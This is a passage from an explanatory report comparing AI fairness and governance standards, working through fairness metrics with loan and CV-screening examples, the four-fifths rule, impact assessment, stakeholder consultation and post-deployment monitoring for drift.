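Demographic parity is the only one of the four metrics that a tester can calculate without knowing the true outcomes, so it suits the CV program if the employer's records of who was "suitable" reflect prejudice. If the records are sound, equal opportunity is usually more informative.

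### The first loan example: a pass on two tests

ISO/IEC TR 24027 works through two invented loan examples in an annex. In the first, loan officers had rejected 25% of immigrants' applications over many years, and a lender wants to automate their work. Before testing, the lender decides to accept a model if demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold to within 2%. It leaves out false positives because it considers rejecting a creditworthy applicant worse than approving a bad risk.

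The first version of the model rejects 20% of immigrants and 10% of other applicants, so it fails. The lender removes sensitive factors from the training data and tests a new version on 100 people from each group:

| | Immigrants | Non-immigrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 88 | 89 | |
| Would repay, rejected | 2 | 1 | |
| Would not repay, approved | 0 | 1 | |
| Would not repay, rejected | 10 | 9 | |
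| Approval rate | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| True positive rate | 88/90 = 97.8% | 89/90 = 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| False positive rate | 0/10 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% | 10 points |

The new model passes both chosen tests, and ISO/IEC describe it as ready to deploy. At the same tolerance, it would fail predictive equality and therefore equalized odds. The lender can defend ignoring this gap because it gave its reason in advance. A critic could reply that the model's only mistaken approval went to a non-immigrant.

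The result also depends on what "2%" means. The approval rates of 90% and 88% are two percentage points apart, which is just within the tolerance. But 88 is 2.2% less than 90, so the model would fail if the lender had meant a relative difference. The relative difference is larger for rejections, because the immigrants' rejection rate of 12% is a fifth higher than the other group's 10%. A tolerance is therefore incomplete until the team specifies whether it applies to a difference or a ratio, and of which rate.

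A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It would have to estimate the missing figures or, as an experiment, lend to some applicants it would otherwise reject.

### The second loan example: equal approvals, unequal mistakes

In the other example, a business wants to enter a new market using anonymised data that gives only a partial picture of creditworthiness. It chooses demographic parity as its only metric and sets a tolerance of 1%. The model approves exactly 70% of each group and passes:

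| | Immigrants | Non-immigrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 65 | 65 | |
| Would repay, rejected | 15 | 5 | |
| Would not repay, approved | 5 | 5 | |
| Would not repay, rejected | 15 | 25 | |
| Approval rate | 70% | 70% | None |
| True positive rate | 65/80 = 81% | 65/70 = 93% | 12 points |
| False positive rate | 5/20 = 25% | 5/30 = 17% | 8 points |

The model fails the other three tests. Of the 30 applicants rejected in each group, 15 immigrants would have repaid, compared with only 5 non-immigrants. Immigrants are better risks as a group, since 80% would repay compared with 70% of non-immigrants, but the equal approval rates don't reflect this. The business accepts the errors because entering the market costs it little. ISO/IEC concede that this decision could be controversial and lead to accusations of discrimination.

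This business set a stricter tolerance than the first lender but approved a much worse model, because the choice of metric mattered far more than how strict the tolerance was.

A model can pass all four tests and still be useless. If a lender rejects everyone, its approval, true positive and false positive rates are zero in every group, so every gap is zero. A team therefore needs a minimum standard of accuracy too. ISO/IEC suggest limiting false positives or false negatives as well as setting a limit on overall accuracy. They also mention two alternatives, minimax fairness and Pareto fairness, but do not explain them. Minimax fairness means making the error rate of the worst-served group as low as possible. Pareto fairness means that no group's errors can be reduced without increasing another's. Making the model worse for everyone would not help a team meet either standard.

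### How many people does a test need?

Two groups of 100 are too small to check a tolerance of two points. ISO/IEC do not calculate the effect of chance on their example, but the usual formula for comparing two independent samples gives an approximate margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people tested, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. For approval rates of 88% and 90% with 100 people in each group, the margin is

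1.96 × √[0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100] ≈ 0.087

The measured gap is therefore 2 points, plus or minus about 8.7. The data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from almost 11 points against immigrants to almost 7 points in their favour, so the lender cannot tell from this test whether its model meets the tolerance.

The lender would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to reduce the margin to 2 points. Even then, a measured gap of 2 points would give an interval from 0 to 4. The lender would have to measure a smaller gap or test more people to show with confidence that the true gap is below 2 points.

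The false positive rates are even less certain because they come from only ten people in each group. If the true rate were 10% for immigrants too, the model would still make no such mistakes among ten immigrants about 35% of the time. So the 10-point gap is a reason to collect more data, but it is weak evidence of unequal treatment. If the true rate is about 10% in both groups, a margin of 2 points would require about 1,700 people in each group who would not repay, and finding them would take about 17,000 applicants per group.

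ISO/IEC say that validation tests should take place at a "statistically significant scale", but they don't say how large that is. Many employers will never have 1,900 applicants from a small ethnic group, let alone from one sex within it. They can pool several years of results, test the program on artificial pairs of CVs, or report that the evidence is too weak to decide. A very small test will rarely find a statistically significant gap, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the groups fare equally well.

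### Why some metrics cannot all hold

Some metrics also conflict, and more data would not solve that. Schwartz and colleagues warn that certain combinations of metrics are impossible to satisfy except in special cases, usually because the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its people who have the outcome that the model predicts. In the second loan example, the base rates are 80% and 70%.

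A group's approval rate depends on its base rate, p, and on how the model treats good and bad risks:

approval rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same true and false positive rates. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's then gives

gap in approval rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

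Suppose 80% of immigrants and 70% of the others are good risks, and a model approves 90% of good risks and 10% of bad risks in both groups. It then approves 74% of immigrants and 66% of the others. This 8-point gap is the 10-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the approval rates for good and bad risks. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make it useless. A perfect model would have a gap of 10 points.

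The lender could still satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity together, but it would have to treat bad risks in the two groups differently. For instance, it could approve 90% of good risks in each group, none of the immigrants who are bad risks and 30% of the other bad risks. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 72%, but their false positive rates would differ by 30 percentage points.

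NIST SP 1270 describes another conflict, between calibration and balance, in models that produce a score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people with a predicted 80% chance of repaying do repay, whichever group they belong to. Scores are balanced if people who would repay have the same average score in each group, and so do people who would not repay.

With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate. Therefore

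p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

y has to be 4 times (1 − x) for a base rate of 80%, and about 2.3 times (1 − x) for a base rate of 70%. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts every case perfectly. Engineering therefore can't remove this conflict from an imperfect model when base rates differ.

A tolerance allows for small differences in base rates. With the 90% and 10% rates above, approval rates stay within two points of each other as long as base rates differ by no more than 2.5 points. In the first loan example both base rates are 90%, so it is mathematically possible for the model to pass all four tests.

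Recorded base rates may differ because of bias, as when the police arrest one group's reoffenders more often than another's. The team should therefore investigate its labels before deciding which metric to give up. Schwartz and colleagues stress that developers can sometimes reduce bias and still achieve good performance, so a conflict between metrics does not mean that reducing bias must make a model inaccurate.

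### What a metric leaves out

A lender that records only approvals and rejections could pass a test of demographic parity while charging one group much higher interest. The ICO warns that reducing a loan decision to yes or no can hide unfair terms.

Other objections do not concern differences between groups. The ICO gives the example of a private company that scans thousands of faces a day in a public place without the necessary safeguards. This would be unlawful and unfair even if the system were equally accurate for all groups. Conversely, it may be right to distribute aid unequally if some people need it more.

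Most fairness metrics also use only data on what happened, so they can't show what would have happened to the same person in another group. Researchers have therefore proposed counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. NIST SP 1270 describes such causal methods as promising, but a tester has to decide what else about the person would have been different. A tester can easily change "Mr" to "Ms" on a CV, but working out what career the same applicant would have had as a woman is much harder.

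These are good reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of fairness, but the test is still useful. It can reveal that a model rejects good applicants from one group more than twice as often as good applicants from another, as in the second loan example.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice has long used a fixed threshold, the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a hiring process as having an adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer selects 10% of male applicants, a rate below 8% for women would count as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can respond by showing that its procedure is related to the job and necessary for the business.

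The rule is simple enough for any employer to apply, but its weaknesses are considerable:

- It can react strongly to one person. If an employer interviews 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 67%. One more interview for a woman would make it 100%.
- It can miss large, reliable differences. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 10% and 8.1% pass, although 190 fewer women get through and chance would almost never produce such a gap.
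- Its strictness depends on how selective the employer is. Rates of 3% and 2% fail, while rates of 100% and 80% pass.
- It ignores whether the employer rejected the right people.

The four-fifths rule covers employment, not lending, but applying it to the lenders' models shows how lenient it can be. The first lender's original model approved 80% of immigrants and 90% of other applicants, a ratio of 89%. It would have passed the rule, although it failed the lender's own test by a wide margin. Both models the lenders accepted would also have passed.

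US courts often use tests of statistical significance as well as the ratio, to estimate whether chance could explain a gap. Schwartz and colleagues note that federal appeal courts disagree about whether a person who claims discrimination must also show practical significance, meaning the gap is large enough to matter. New York City's audit law for hiring software uses similar ratios but sets no pass mark.

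The rule's future is now in doubt. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

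The legal opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims over disparate impact, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Some employers may still need data on race and sex under state law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Employers therefore still have reason to compare selection rates, even if federal agencies stop using 80% as a warning sign.

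### Does every use need its own number?

Fairness depends on context, which is a good reason not to set one tolerance for every system. A single tolerance would also need a single metric, which is impractical because fairness metrics conflict with each other.

However, the four-fifths rule shows that a threshold for one kind of decision can serve as a warning without settling whether the decision was fair. Several of the rule's faults come from its design, and a better one could require a minimum sample size or an estimate of uncertainty. A regulator or trade body could similarly set a default tolerance for CV screening and let employers depart from it if they gave reasons. The danger is that developers would treat the tolerance as a target and adjust their programs until they just passed.

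Letting each organisation set its own tolerance also carries a risk, as the second loan example shows. The business judged its own context, chose the one test its model could pass and had a commercial interest in the result. Fixing the tolerance before testing prevents a business from changing it afterwards, but the business can still choose a convenient metric.

A standard could reduce this problem without setting any number. It could require a team to record, before it sees the results, its metric, its tolerance, the form of the comparison and the number of people it will test. It could also require the team to publish its results on the other metrics in TR 24027 alongside the chosen one. This would take little extra work, because all four metrics come from the same table of decisions and outcomes. The second business could still have used demographic parity, but it would have had to disclose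 that creditworthy immigrants were 12 points less likely to get a loan.

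## Assessing impact and consulting the people affected

A fairness metric compares only the groups and decisions that a team has thought to measure. An impact assessment is a broader study of how a system could affect people's lives, and consulting those people can reveal effects that developers would not have guessed. IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC 42001 require an impact assessment, while ISO/IEC TR 24027 and NIST SP 1270 only recommend one. All four have weaker provisions on consultation, and none requires an organisation to give affected people a share in its decisions.

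### When an assessment starts, and who signs it

| Document | First assessment | Repeats | Who signs | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003 | At the business case | At regular intervals and in a new setting (recommended) | The accountable position | Readers of the bias profile |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation decides | At planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change | Not specified | The organisation decides |
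| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | While analysing requirements (advice) | When the setting, uses, data or social norms change (advice) | Not specified | Not specified |
| NIST SP 1270 | Early, with consultation before the decision to build (advice) | At a "reasonable cadence" (advice) | Not specified | Not specified |

Clause 8 of IEEE 7003 starts with the business case, the argument that a project is worth its cost, so creators have to think about harm while they can still drop the project before much money has been spent on it. Once the employer has paid for the CV program and trained its recruiters, even a damning assessment may lead only to small corrections. Clause 8 also requires two inventories of risks and a signature from whoever holds the accountable position. The signature makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had mentioned the risk, though it doesn't make the assessment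 accurate.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify when impact assessment should start. Under the guidance on development in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, an organisation need only consider at which stages to assess impact, so the employer could wait until the week before launch.

Clause 6.1.4 is firmer about what the assessment must contain. It must cover the consequences of deploying the system, of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and must take account of the society and jurisdictions where people will use it. A foreseeable misuse of the CV program would be a manager using it to decide which existing staff to make redundant. The employer then uses the results in its risk assessment, for example to decide whether to accept that some carers would stay out of work for months longer.

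Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to repeat its impact assessment at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. The matching clause on risk assessment also covers significant changes that "occur" without being proposed. Suppose a nearby hospital closes and the employer receives hundreds of applications from former nurses, many with career gaps. Nobody proposed this change, so the employer would have to repeat its risk assessment but could leave the impact assessment until the next planned date. The difference may be a drafting slip, but an organisation that follows the wording exactly could go a year or more without assessing the impact of such a change.

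Annex A has four controls on impact assessment, A.5.2 to A.5.5. Even if the employer left them out, it would still have to do an assessment, because Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 require one. The controls add that the organisation must assess impacts throughout the system's life and keep the results for a defined period. The accompanying guidance suggests considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or whole societies. It also gives children, disabled people, older people and workers as examples of groups whose needs the organisation should consider. Carers are not among the examples, so the employer would have to think of them itself.

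ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone to sign the impact assessment. Management has to approve the plan for treating risks, but it could do so after reading only a summary of the possible harm. The organisation can choose whether to disclose the results of the assessment, and it defines which interested parties are relevant enough to see them. The standard gives a rejected applicant no right to see the assessment.

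SP 1270 has no rule on signatures either, although NIST warns against letting developers control the assessment of their own system. NIST also explains that repeating an assessment matters because people use systems in ways nobody planned, which leaves the original assessment out of date. It still considers assessments worthwhile because an organisation has to state its risks and document what it did about them.

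ISO/IEC TR 24027 suggests a simple way to link early and late assessments. While analysing requirements, the team lists its concerns about each group, along with the possible benefits. A "human impact assessment" in a later phase then checks whether the team has dealt with each concern. If the list included "may reject people returning from caring", someone would have to look for evidence of this before closing the concern. However, the later assessment revisits only the concerns on the list, so a group that the team overlooked at the start could remain overlooked.

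### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

SC 42 has since written a separate document on the subject, ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025. The 39-page document covers how to run an assessment and what to record, and includes a template and a list of possible harms and benefits. An annex explains how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001.

The first task is to set the scope. The final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025 lets an organisation assess a whole system or one component, and suggests considering a single assessment for AI systems that work together. The choice of scope can matter a great deal for bias. Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects 20% of suitable carers and 10% of other suitable applicants, and a second program that scores video interviews wrongly rejects the same percentages of those who remain. Each program has a gap of 10 percentage points. Together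 they reject 36% of suitable carers and 19% of the others, a gap of 17 points that separate assessments would miss.

An organisation then sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A sensitive use can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use is constrained by laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies. Ranking job applicants is a sensitive use and, in many places, also a restricted one. According to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, organisations should base their thresholds on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. They should also document what happens when a system crosses a threshold, such as escalation to senior staff or an additional review.

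Because a full assessment takes time, the draft allows organisations to triage systems, using a shorter assessment to decide which are risky enough to need the full one. Organisations that do this should document what they mean by "high-risk". Triage is sensible for a company with hundreds of AI tools, but it relies heavily on the least thorough step. If developers who have never thought about carers fill in the short form, they may class the CV program as low-risk and never reach the stage where they would have consulted any.

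The draft is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about when to repeat an assessment. The reasons include changes in the law, in the people with an interest in the system, and in the system's users, data, performance or surroundings. The organisation should finish the new assessment before it makes the change. That works for a planned update, but not for a change the company doesn't control, such as the hospital closure.

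CMS reports that an organisation's procedures should specify who signs off an assessment and when it needs outside validation. Regular reviews then keep the assessment up to date. These points cover sign-off, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, but the organisation still chooses who signs.

CMS overstates much of this by saying that organisations "must" do it. ISO/IEC 42005 provides guidance, and its final draft uses "should" and "can" for these steps. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using ISO/IEC 42005, and following it is not the same as carrying out the fundamental rights impact assessment in EU law. ISO/IEC 42005 is probably most useful as a checklist. *Impact Matters!*, a proposed method for auditing AI projects, considers the same topics important, including unintended use, misuse and the effects on the people concerned (*Impact Matters!*, 2026).

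The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 justifies this work by saying that an organisation that acts on impacts can "assure affected interested parties" that it has properly considered those impacts. However, an employer could try to give carers that assurance without consulting any of them.

### Naming people, asking them and letting them decide

The employer could list carers in a document, ask some of them about the CV program, or let them help decide whether to use it. It could call any of these "stakeholder involvement" in its annual report, but they give carers very different amounts of influence.

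The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, has a workbook that makes similar distinctions. As *Reality Check* (2025) describes it, a team first identifies the groups a system is most likely to harm, then chooses how closely to involve them, from informing or consulting them to treating them as partners or empowering them. The greater the potential harm, the more the team involves them. TR 24027 also has a team define levels of engagement early on, but doesn't specify them.

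**Identifying people.** IEEE 7003 has the most demanding rule. Clause 6 requires creators to identify stakeholders, give their reasons, and use input from stakeholders they have already identified. The CV team might start with recruiters, who mention a charity that helps people return to work. The charity might then point out that many carers look after an elderly parent, not a child, and that some carers are men. A team that had assumed all carers were mothers would learn that its test data leaves these people out. However, a team that begins with three colleagues from the personnel department may hear only about other colleagues, because the method depends on who is asked first.

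ISO/IEC 42001 defines an interested party broadly, including anyone who only believes that a decision affects them. But Clause 4.2 lets the organisation decide which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. The employer could list carers as relevant, note that they want equal treatment, and decide to address other matters instead. An auditor would find that it had made all three decisions.

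TR 24027 suggests dividing stakeholders more finely, by how bias affects them, how able they are to use the system and how much they know about it. For the CV program, this might separate carers who apply alone from those who apply through a recruitment agency, which can explain how the ranking works.

TR 24027 warns that identifying the groups a system might affect is typically insufficient "without direct input from those groups". It recommends getting this input through participatory design, in which people outside the development team help to shape a system, or through ethnographic methods, such as observing people in their own surroundings. Asking a member of the design team who belongs to an affected group is not always enough, because one person cannot represent every view within the group.

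NIST SP 1270 gives much the same warning. It advises that using employees' demographic traits to find problems is not sufficient and may not be fair to those employees. A recruiter who once took three years off to care for her father may have useful things to say about the CV program, but she also has a job and a manager, and may have reason not to criticise the project.

SP 1270 also describes a method in which the organisation lists its own assumptions and compares them with what affected groups expect. This would suit a meeting with those groups before the organisation decides whether to build the system. For example, an employer might write that long service shows loyalty, and carers might reply that they left their last job to look after someone, not because they lacked loyalty.

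SP 1270 also mentions participatory design, but only as one of several related approaches. It gives far more space to human-centred design, which places users at the core of the process. The users of the CV program are recruiters, so a hurried team could involve users at every step without ever meeting an applicant. SP 1270 does ask teams to study the wider social setting, which would lead a careful team to look beyond the recruiters.

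IEEE 7003 recommends consulting outsiders about risk but does not require it. ISO/IEC 42001 has the weakest advice. Its guidance on impacts recommends consulting experts, such as researchers, subject specialists and users, "where necessary" to understand the effects on individuals. Elsewhere, the guidance lists "engagement of interested parties" among the matters to consider in a development process. Top management must consider changes in interested parties' needs and expectations at each review, but the standard does not tell managers to ask those parties about the changes.

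None of the four documents requires an organisation to give the people affected a say in its decisions. Under IEEE 7003, outside advocates can argue for a tighter boundary of acceptability, but the system's creators set the boundary and whoever holds the accountable position signs it off. Under ISO/IEC 42001, management accepts the remaining risk. SP 1270 mentions co-design and ISO/IEC TR 24027 mentions participatory design. Both methods could give people real influence, depending on what the organisation agrees to in advance. For instance, the employer could promise not to launch the CV program until a carers' organisation had agreed to the maximum gap in rejection rates.

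### What happens in AI projects

The best recent evidence on participation comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which compares what official guidance recommends with what companies do. The researchers analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. They also surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most of the survey questions concerned one real system that the respondent had worked on, which makes it harder to report good intentions instead of actual practice.

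Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders in order to shift decision-making power towards the people affected, and 22 hoped that involving them would help developers anticipate risks.

The survey found little sign of the first aim. When Kallina and colleagues asked why teams involved other people, 58% of respondents chose understanding stakeholders' needs and 48% chose making the system easier to use. Only 11% chose giving agency to the people the system affects. Just 28% chose legal requirements, but those who did tended to rank them as very important.

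The gap was widest for people who never touch the system, such as the applicants whom the CV program ranks:

| Group | Respondents who said the system affects them | Respondents who involved them |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who are not users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58% of respondents had involved typical end users. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group that they expected the system to affect, but the survey could have detected only a very large difference. Only about 36 of the 130 respondents said that their system affected the public, and about five had involved the public at all.

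Timing also limited people's influence. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after someone has decided what the system is for. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. None had set a system's objectives together with its users or others it would affect, although three had used outsiders' views to check objectives that managers had already set. An applicant who tests the CV program at this stage could say that a button is hard to find, but it would be too late to question whether software should rank applicants at all.

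The interviews suggest why this persists. Eight interviewees said what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers responded only to possible damage to the company's reputation.

These figures are not precise estimates for the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and found the rest through their own online networks. The interviewees were volunteers who seemed to care about participation more than most, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described. The study did not test whether any of the four documents changes what companies do, or whether an impact assessment leads to a fairer system.

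Kallina and colleagues cite earlier research with similar findings. One analysis covered 80 academic articles about software that researchers had developed with outside stakeholders. In most of the projects, the stakeholders had no power over the main objectives. Kallina and colleagues also cite interviews with AI practitioners who knew a lot about public participation but had rarely seen it in practice. The practitioners blamed a lack of time and money, whereas NIST maintains in SP 1270 that involving a range of people takes deliberate planning but not necessarily a large budget. Both may be right, since a few meetings cost little but can become expensive if they delay a launch.

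The views of the people consulted are harder to find. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It counts research as empirical only if it involves industry practitioners, so it can show how developers experience consultation, but not whether carers or patients felt heard.

### Is consultation just a formality?

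Critics object that a company can hold a meeting, record it and carry on as before. Kallina and colleagues cite the argument that involving people does not necessarily serve ethical goals unless they have real authority over decisions. One of their interviewees described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Such a consultation may be worse than none, because the company can later cite it as evidence that the affected groups approved.

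The main reply is that people can supply useful information without having a vote. TR 24027 gives the example of designers who build a facial recognition system around the contour of the face and forget that some people cover part of their face for cultural or religious reasons. Anyone from such a group could easily point this out, and the designers would have a commercial reason to listen. *Reality Check* similarly argues that early engagement can reveal harms before development begins and help teams reduce them before they become entrenched.

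Handing over the decision also has problems. Carers might disagree about whether the CV program should ignore career gaps or count caring as experience, and it is not obvious who should speak for them. The employer would remain legally responsible for the result, whoever had voted for it.

This reply works well for unintended mistakes. It works less well where the employer benefits from the bias, as it would if rewarding unbroken service reduced staff turnover. In that case the employer already understands the carers' objection and would learn nothing new from another meeting. Carers would need some power over the decision, or a law that protects them.

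The reply also depends on the company asking early enough to change its plans, which Kallina and colleagues found companies rarely do. That is a reason to consult sooner, as IEEE 7003 and SP 1270 call for, rather than to give up on consultation.

An outsider could tell a real consultation from a token one if the organisation kept a dated record of what it asked, what people answered, what it changed in response and why it rejected other suggestions. For example, the record might show that a carers' charity objected to the reward for unbroken service in February, two months before the employer chose a supplier, and that the employer kept the reward because of the cost of replacing staff. The charity could then challenge that reason. IEEE 7003's bias profile would be a natural place for this record. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the employer could keep the whole assessment to itself, so the charity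 might never learn what became of its advice.

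## Monitoring and auditing a system in use

An impact assessment can only predict how a system will affect people, but once the system is in use, the organisation can observe its actual effects. People often call this "continuous auditing", a term that covers three activities used to find different problems.

Monitoring means tracking a system's inputs and outputs while it runs. For example, the employer with the CV program could count how many carers the program rejects each month. Re-evaluation means testing the system again at intervals, perhaps by running the same pairs of CVs through it every six months. A process audit examines the organisation instead of the system. The auditor checks whether the employer did the monthly count and the six-monthly test and acted on the results.

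| Document | Monitoring | Re-evaluation | Process audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003 | Part of the process (Clause 9.3) | Recommended at regular intervals | The bias profile gives an auditor a record to check |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Advice | Advice | Suggests outside audits, but of the algorithm |
| NIST SP 1270 | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required, but the organisation chooses what to monitor | Required for risks and impacts, not specifically for fairness tests | Required |

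None of the four documents specifies how often a system in use must be checked. ISO/IEC 42001 requires several checks at "planned intervals", a phrase that would allow an interval of five years.

### How a system becomes biased after release

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes a system behave differently. It can happen even if nobody changes the code.

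Data drift is a change in the inputs. Suppose the CV program shortlists 40% of applicants without a career gap, 30% of those with a gap of under two years and 10% of those with a longer one. At launch, 80% of the carers who apply have short gaps and 20% have long ones, so the program shortlists 26% of carers. Then the local council closes a day centre for older people. Carers stay away from work for longer, and half of those who apply now have long gaps, so the program shortlists only 20% of carers. The difference in shortlisting rates between carers and applicants without a gap has grown from 14 percentage points to 20, although the program treats each CV as it did before.

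Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome being predicted. Unbroken service may once have predicted who would stay, because the employer's fixed hours drove carers out. If the employer introduces flexible hours, carers may stay as long as anyone else, but the program will keep giving them lower scores. The CVs look the same as before, so a check on the inputs would not detect the change. The employer would have to compare the scores with how long people stay, which takes a year or more and covers only the applicants it hired.

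In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The shrinking share of people with career breaks in the CV program's training records is one example, but applicants' decisions about whether to apply can also be part of the loop. Suppose 150 carers apply in the first year and the program shortlists 30 of them, or 20%. Carers hear that they are rarely shortlisted, and two years later only 60 apply, mostly those with the strongest CVs. The program shortlists 18, or 30%. A team that tracked only the rate would report an improvement, even though the number of carers shortlisted had fallen by 40%.

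### IEEE 7003: a list, a frequency and a reason

Under Clause 9.3 of IEEE 7003, creators list the items they will monitor, decide how often to check them and give reasons for that frequency. They look for data drift, concept drift and feedback loops, and then return to the bias profile with what they find. For the CV program, part of the list might look like this:

| Item | What a change could mean | Frequency and reason |
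|---|---|---|
| Length of applicants' career gaps | Data drift | Monthly, because every application contains the information |
| How long recruits with and without gaps stay | Concept drift | Yearly, because nobody can know sooner |
| Share of training records with long gaps | Feedback loop | Before each retraining, because that is when the records affect the program |
| Number of carers who apply | Feedback loop | Quarterly, because monthly numbers are too small |

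The reason matters because checking more often is not always better. Suppose 40 carers apply each month and the program normally shortlists 20% of them. The approximate margin of error for *n* applicants is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/n)

which gives about 12 percentage points for one month's applicants, 7 for a quarter's and 4 for a year's. If the true rate fell from 20% to 15%, a single month's figures would probably not reveal it. A yearly check would have a much better chance, but by then the program could have been rejecting too many carers for most of the year.

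Frequent checks also raise false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of showing a change that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. After a few of these, people may start ignoring the alerts. The employer could instead review the figures each quarter and investigate immediately only if the difference is very large.

When monitoring finds a problem, the team has to return to the bias profile and review its earlier reasoning. If carers now stay as long as other recruits, the original reason for rewarding unbroken service no longer holds. If the team only adjusted the pass mark, the record would still present that reason as true.

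The list in Clause 9.3, like TR 24027's list of concerns, protects only the groups that somebody thinks to include. Creators who sell a system may also find that their customers hold the information they need, such as how long recruits stay. They would have to negotiate access to it before the sale, when they have more bargaining power.

### Averages can hide a growing gap

TR 24027 lists several reasons a model may get worse after release, including changes in social norms, people's behaviour, the mix of people whose data it receives and what the organisation wants from it. The report suggests repeating the techniques used before release, looking for unusual results and automating some of the checks. It gives the example of banks, which introduce credit-scoring models together with an approved process for monitoring them.

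Many organisations already monitor accuracy, but a single overall figure may not reveal unwanted bias. Suppose the CV program handles 1,000 applications, 100 of them from carers, and makes the correct decision for 90% of people in each group. A year later, it makes the correct decision for 72% of carers and 92% of the others. That is 72 correct decisions about carers and 828 about the others, so overall accuracy is still 90%. Separate results for each group, which ISO/IEC also suggest checking before release, would show the problem.

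SP 1270 recommends that organisations deploy additional systems that monitor for possible bias and alert the right staff. Without them, an organisation may not know whether an AI system performs as well in use as it did in the laboratory, or whether new data still resembles the training data.

Such monitoring needs information about people, including their age and sex, and NIST warns that privacy law may restrict its collection. Organisations in US consumer finance and employment often estimate race or ethnicity from people's surnames and where they live, a method called Bayesian improved surname geocoding. These estimates may be good enough to compare large groups, although they will be wrong about many individuals. The method can't identify carers, because caring responsibilities can't be inferred from a surname and address. The employer would have to ask applicants whether they are carers,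 explain why it was asking, and keep the answers from the people who make the decisions.

### ISO/IEC 42001: monitoring whatever the organisation chooses

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how to do it, and when to collect and analyse the results. The organisation must keep evidence of those results. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits, and Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the management system, including trends in the monitoring and audit results.

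An employer could meet Clause 9.1 by measuring how quickly the CV program works, how often it breaks down and how satisfied recruiters are. The employer could produce full records without comparing carers with other applicants.

Control A.6.2.6 of ISO/IEC 42001, on operation and monitoring, requires an organisation that adopts it to cover at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards' reissue of the standard explains that data drift and concept drift can change a system's performance even if it doesn't learn while in use, and that monitoring can show when it needs retraining. The guidance does not mention bias. Its test is whether the system "continues to meet its design goals", so monitoring on that basis would reveal a growing gap between groups only if equal treatment had been one of those goals.

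The guidance also suggests setting acceptable values for each performance metric. Its example is the F1 score, which combines two measures of how well a system finds the right cases. Like accuracy, an overall F1 score can stay the same while one group's results get worse. The organisation should also consider how well people did the same job without AI. This comparison is sensible, but it could make the CV program look good only because the employer's recruiters used to reject even more carers.

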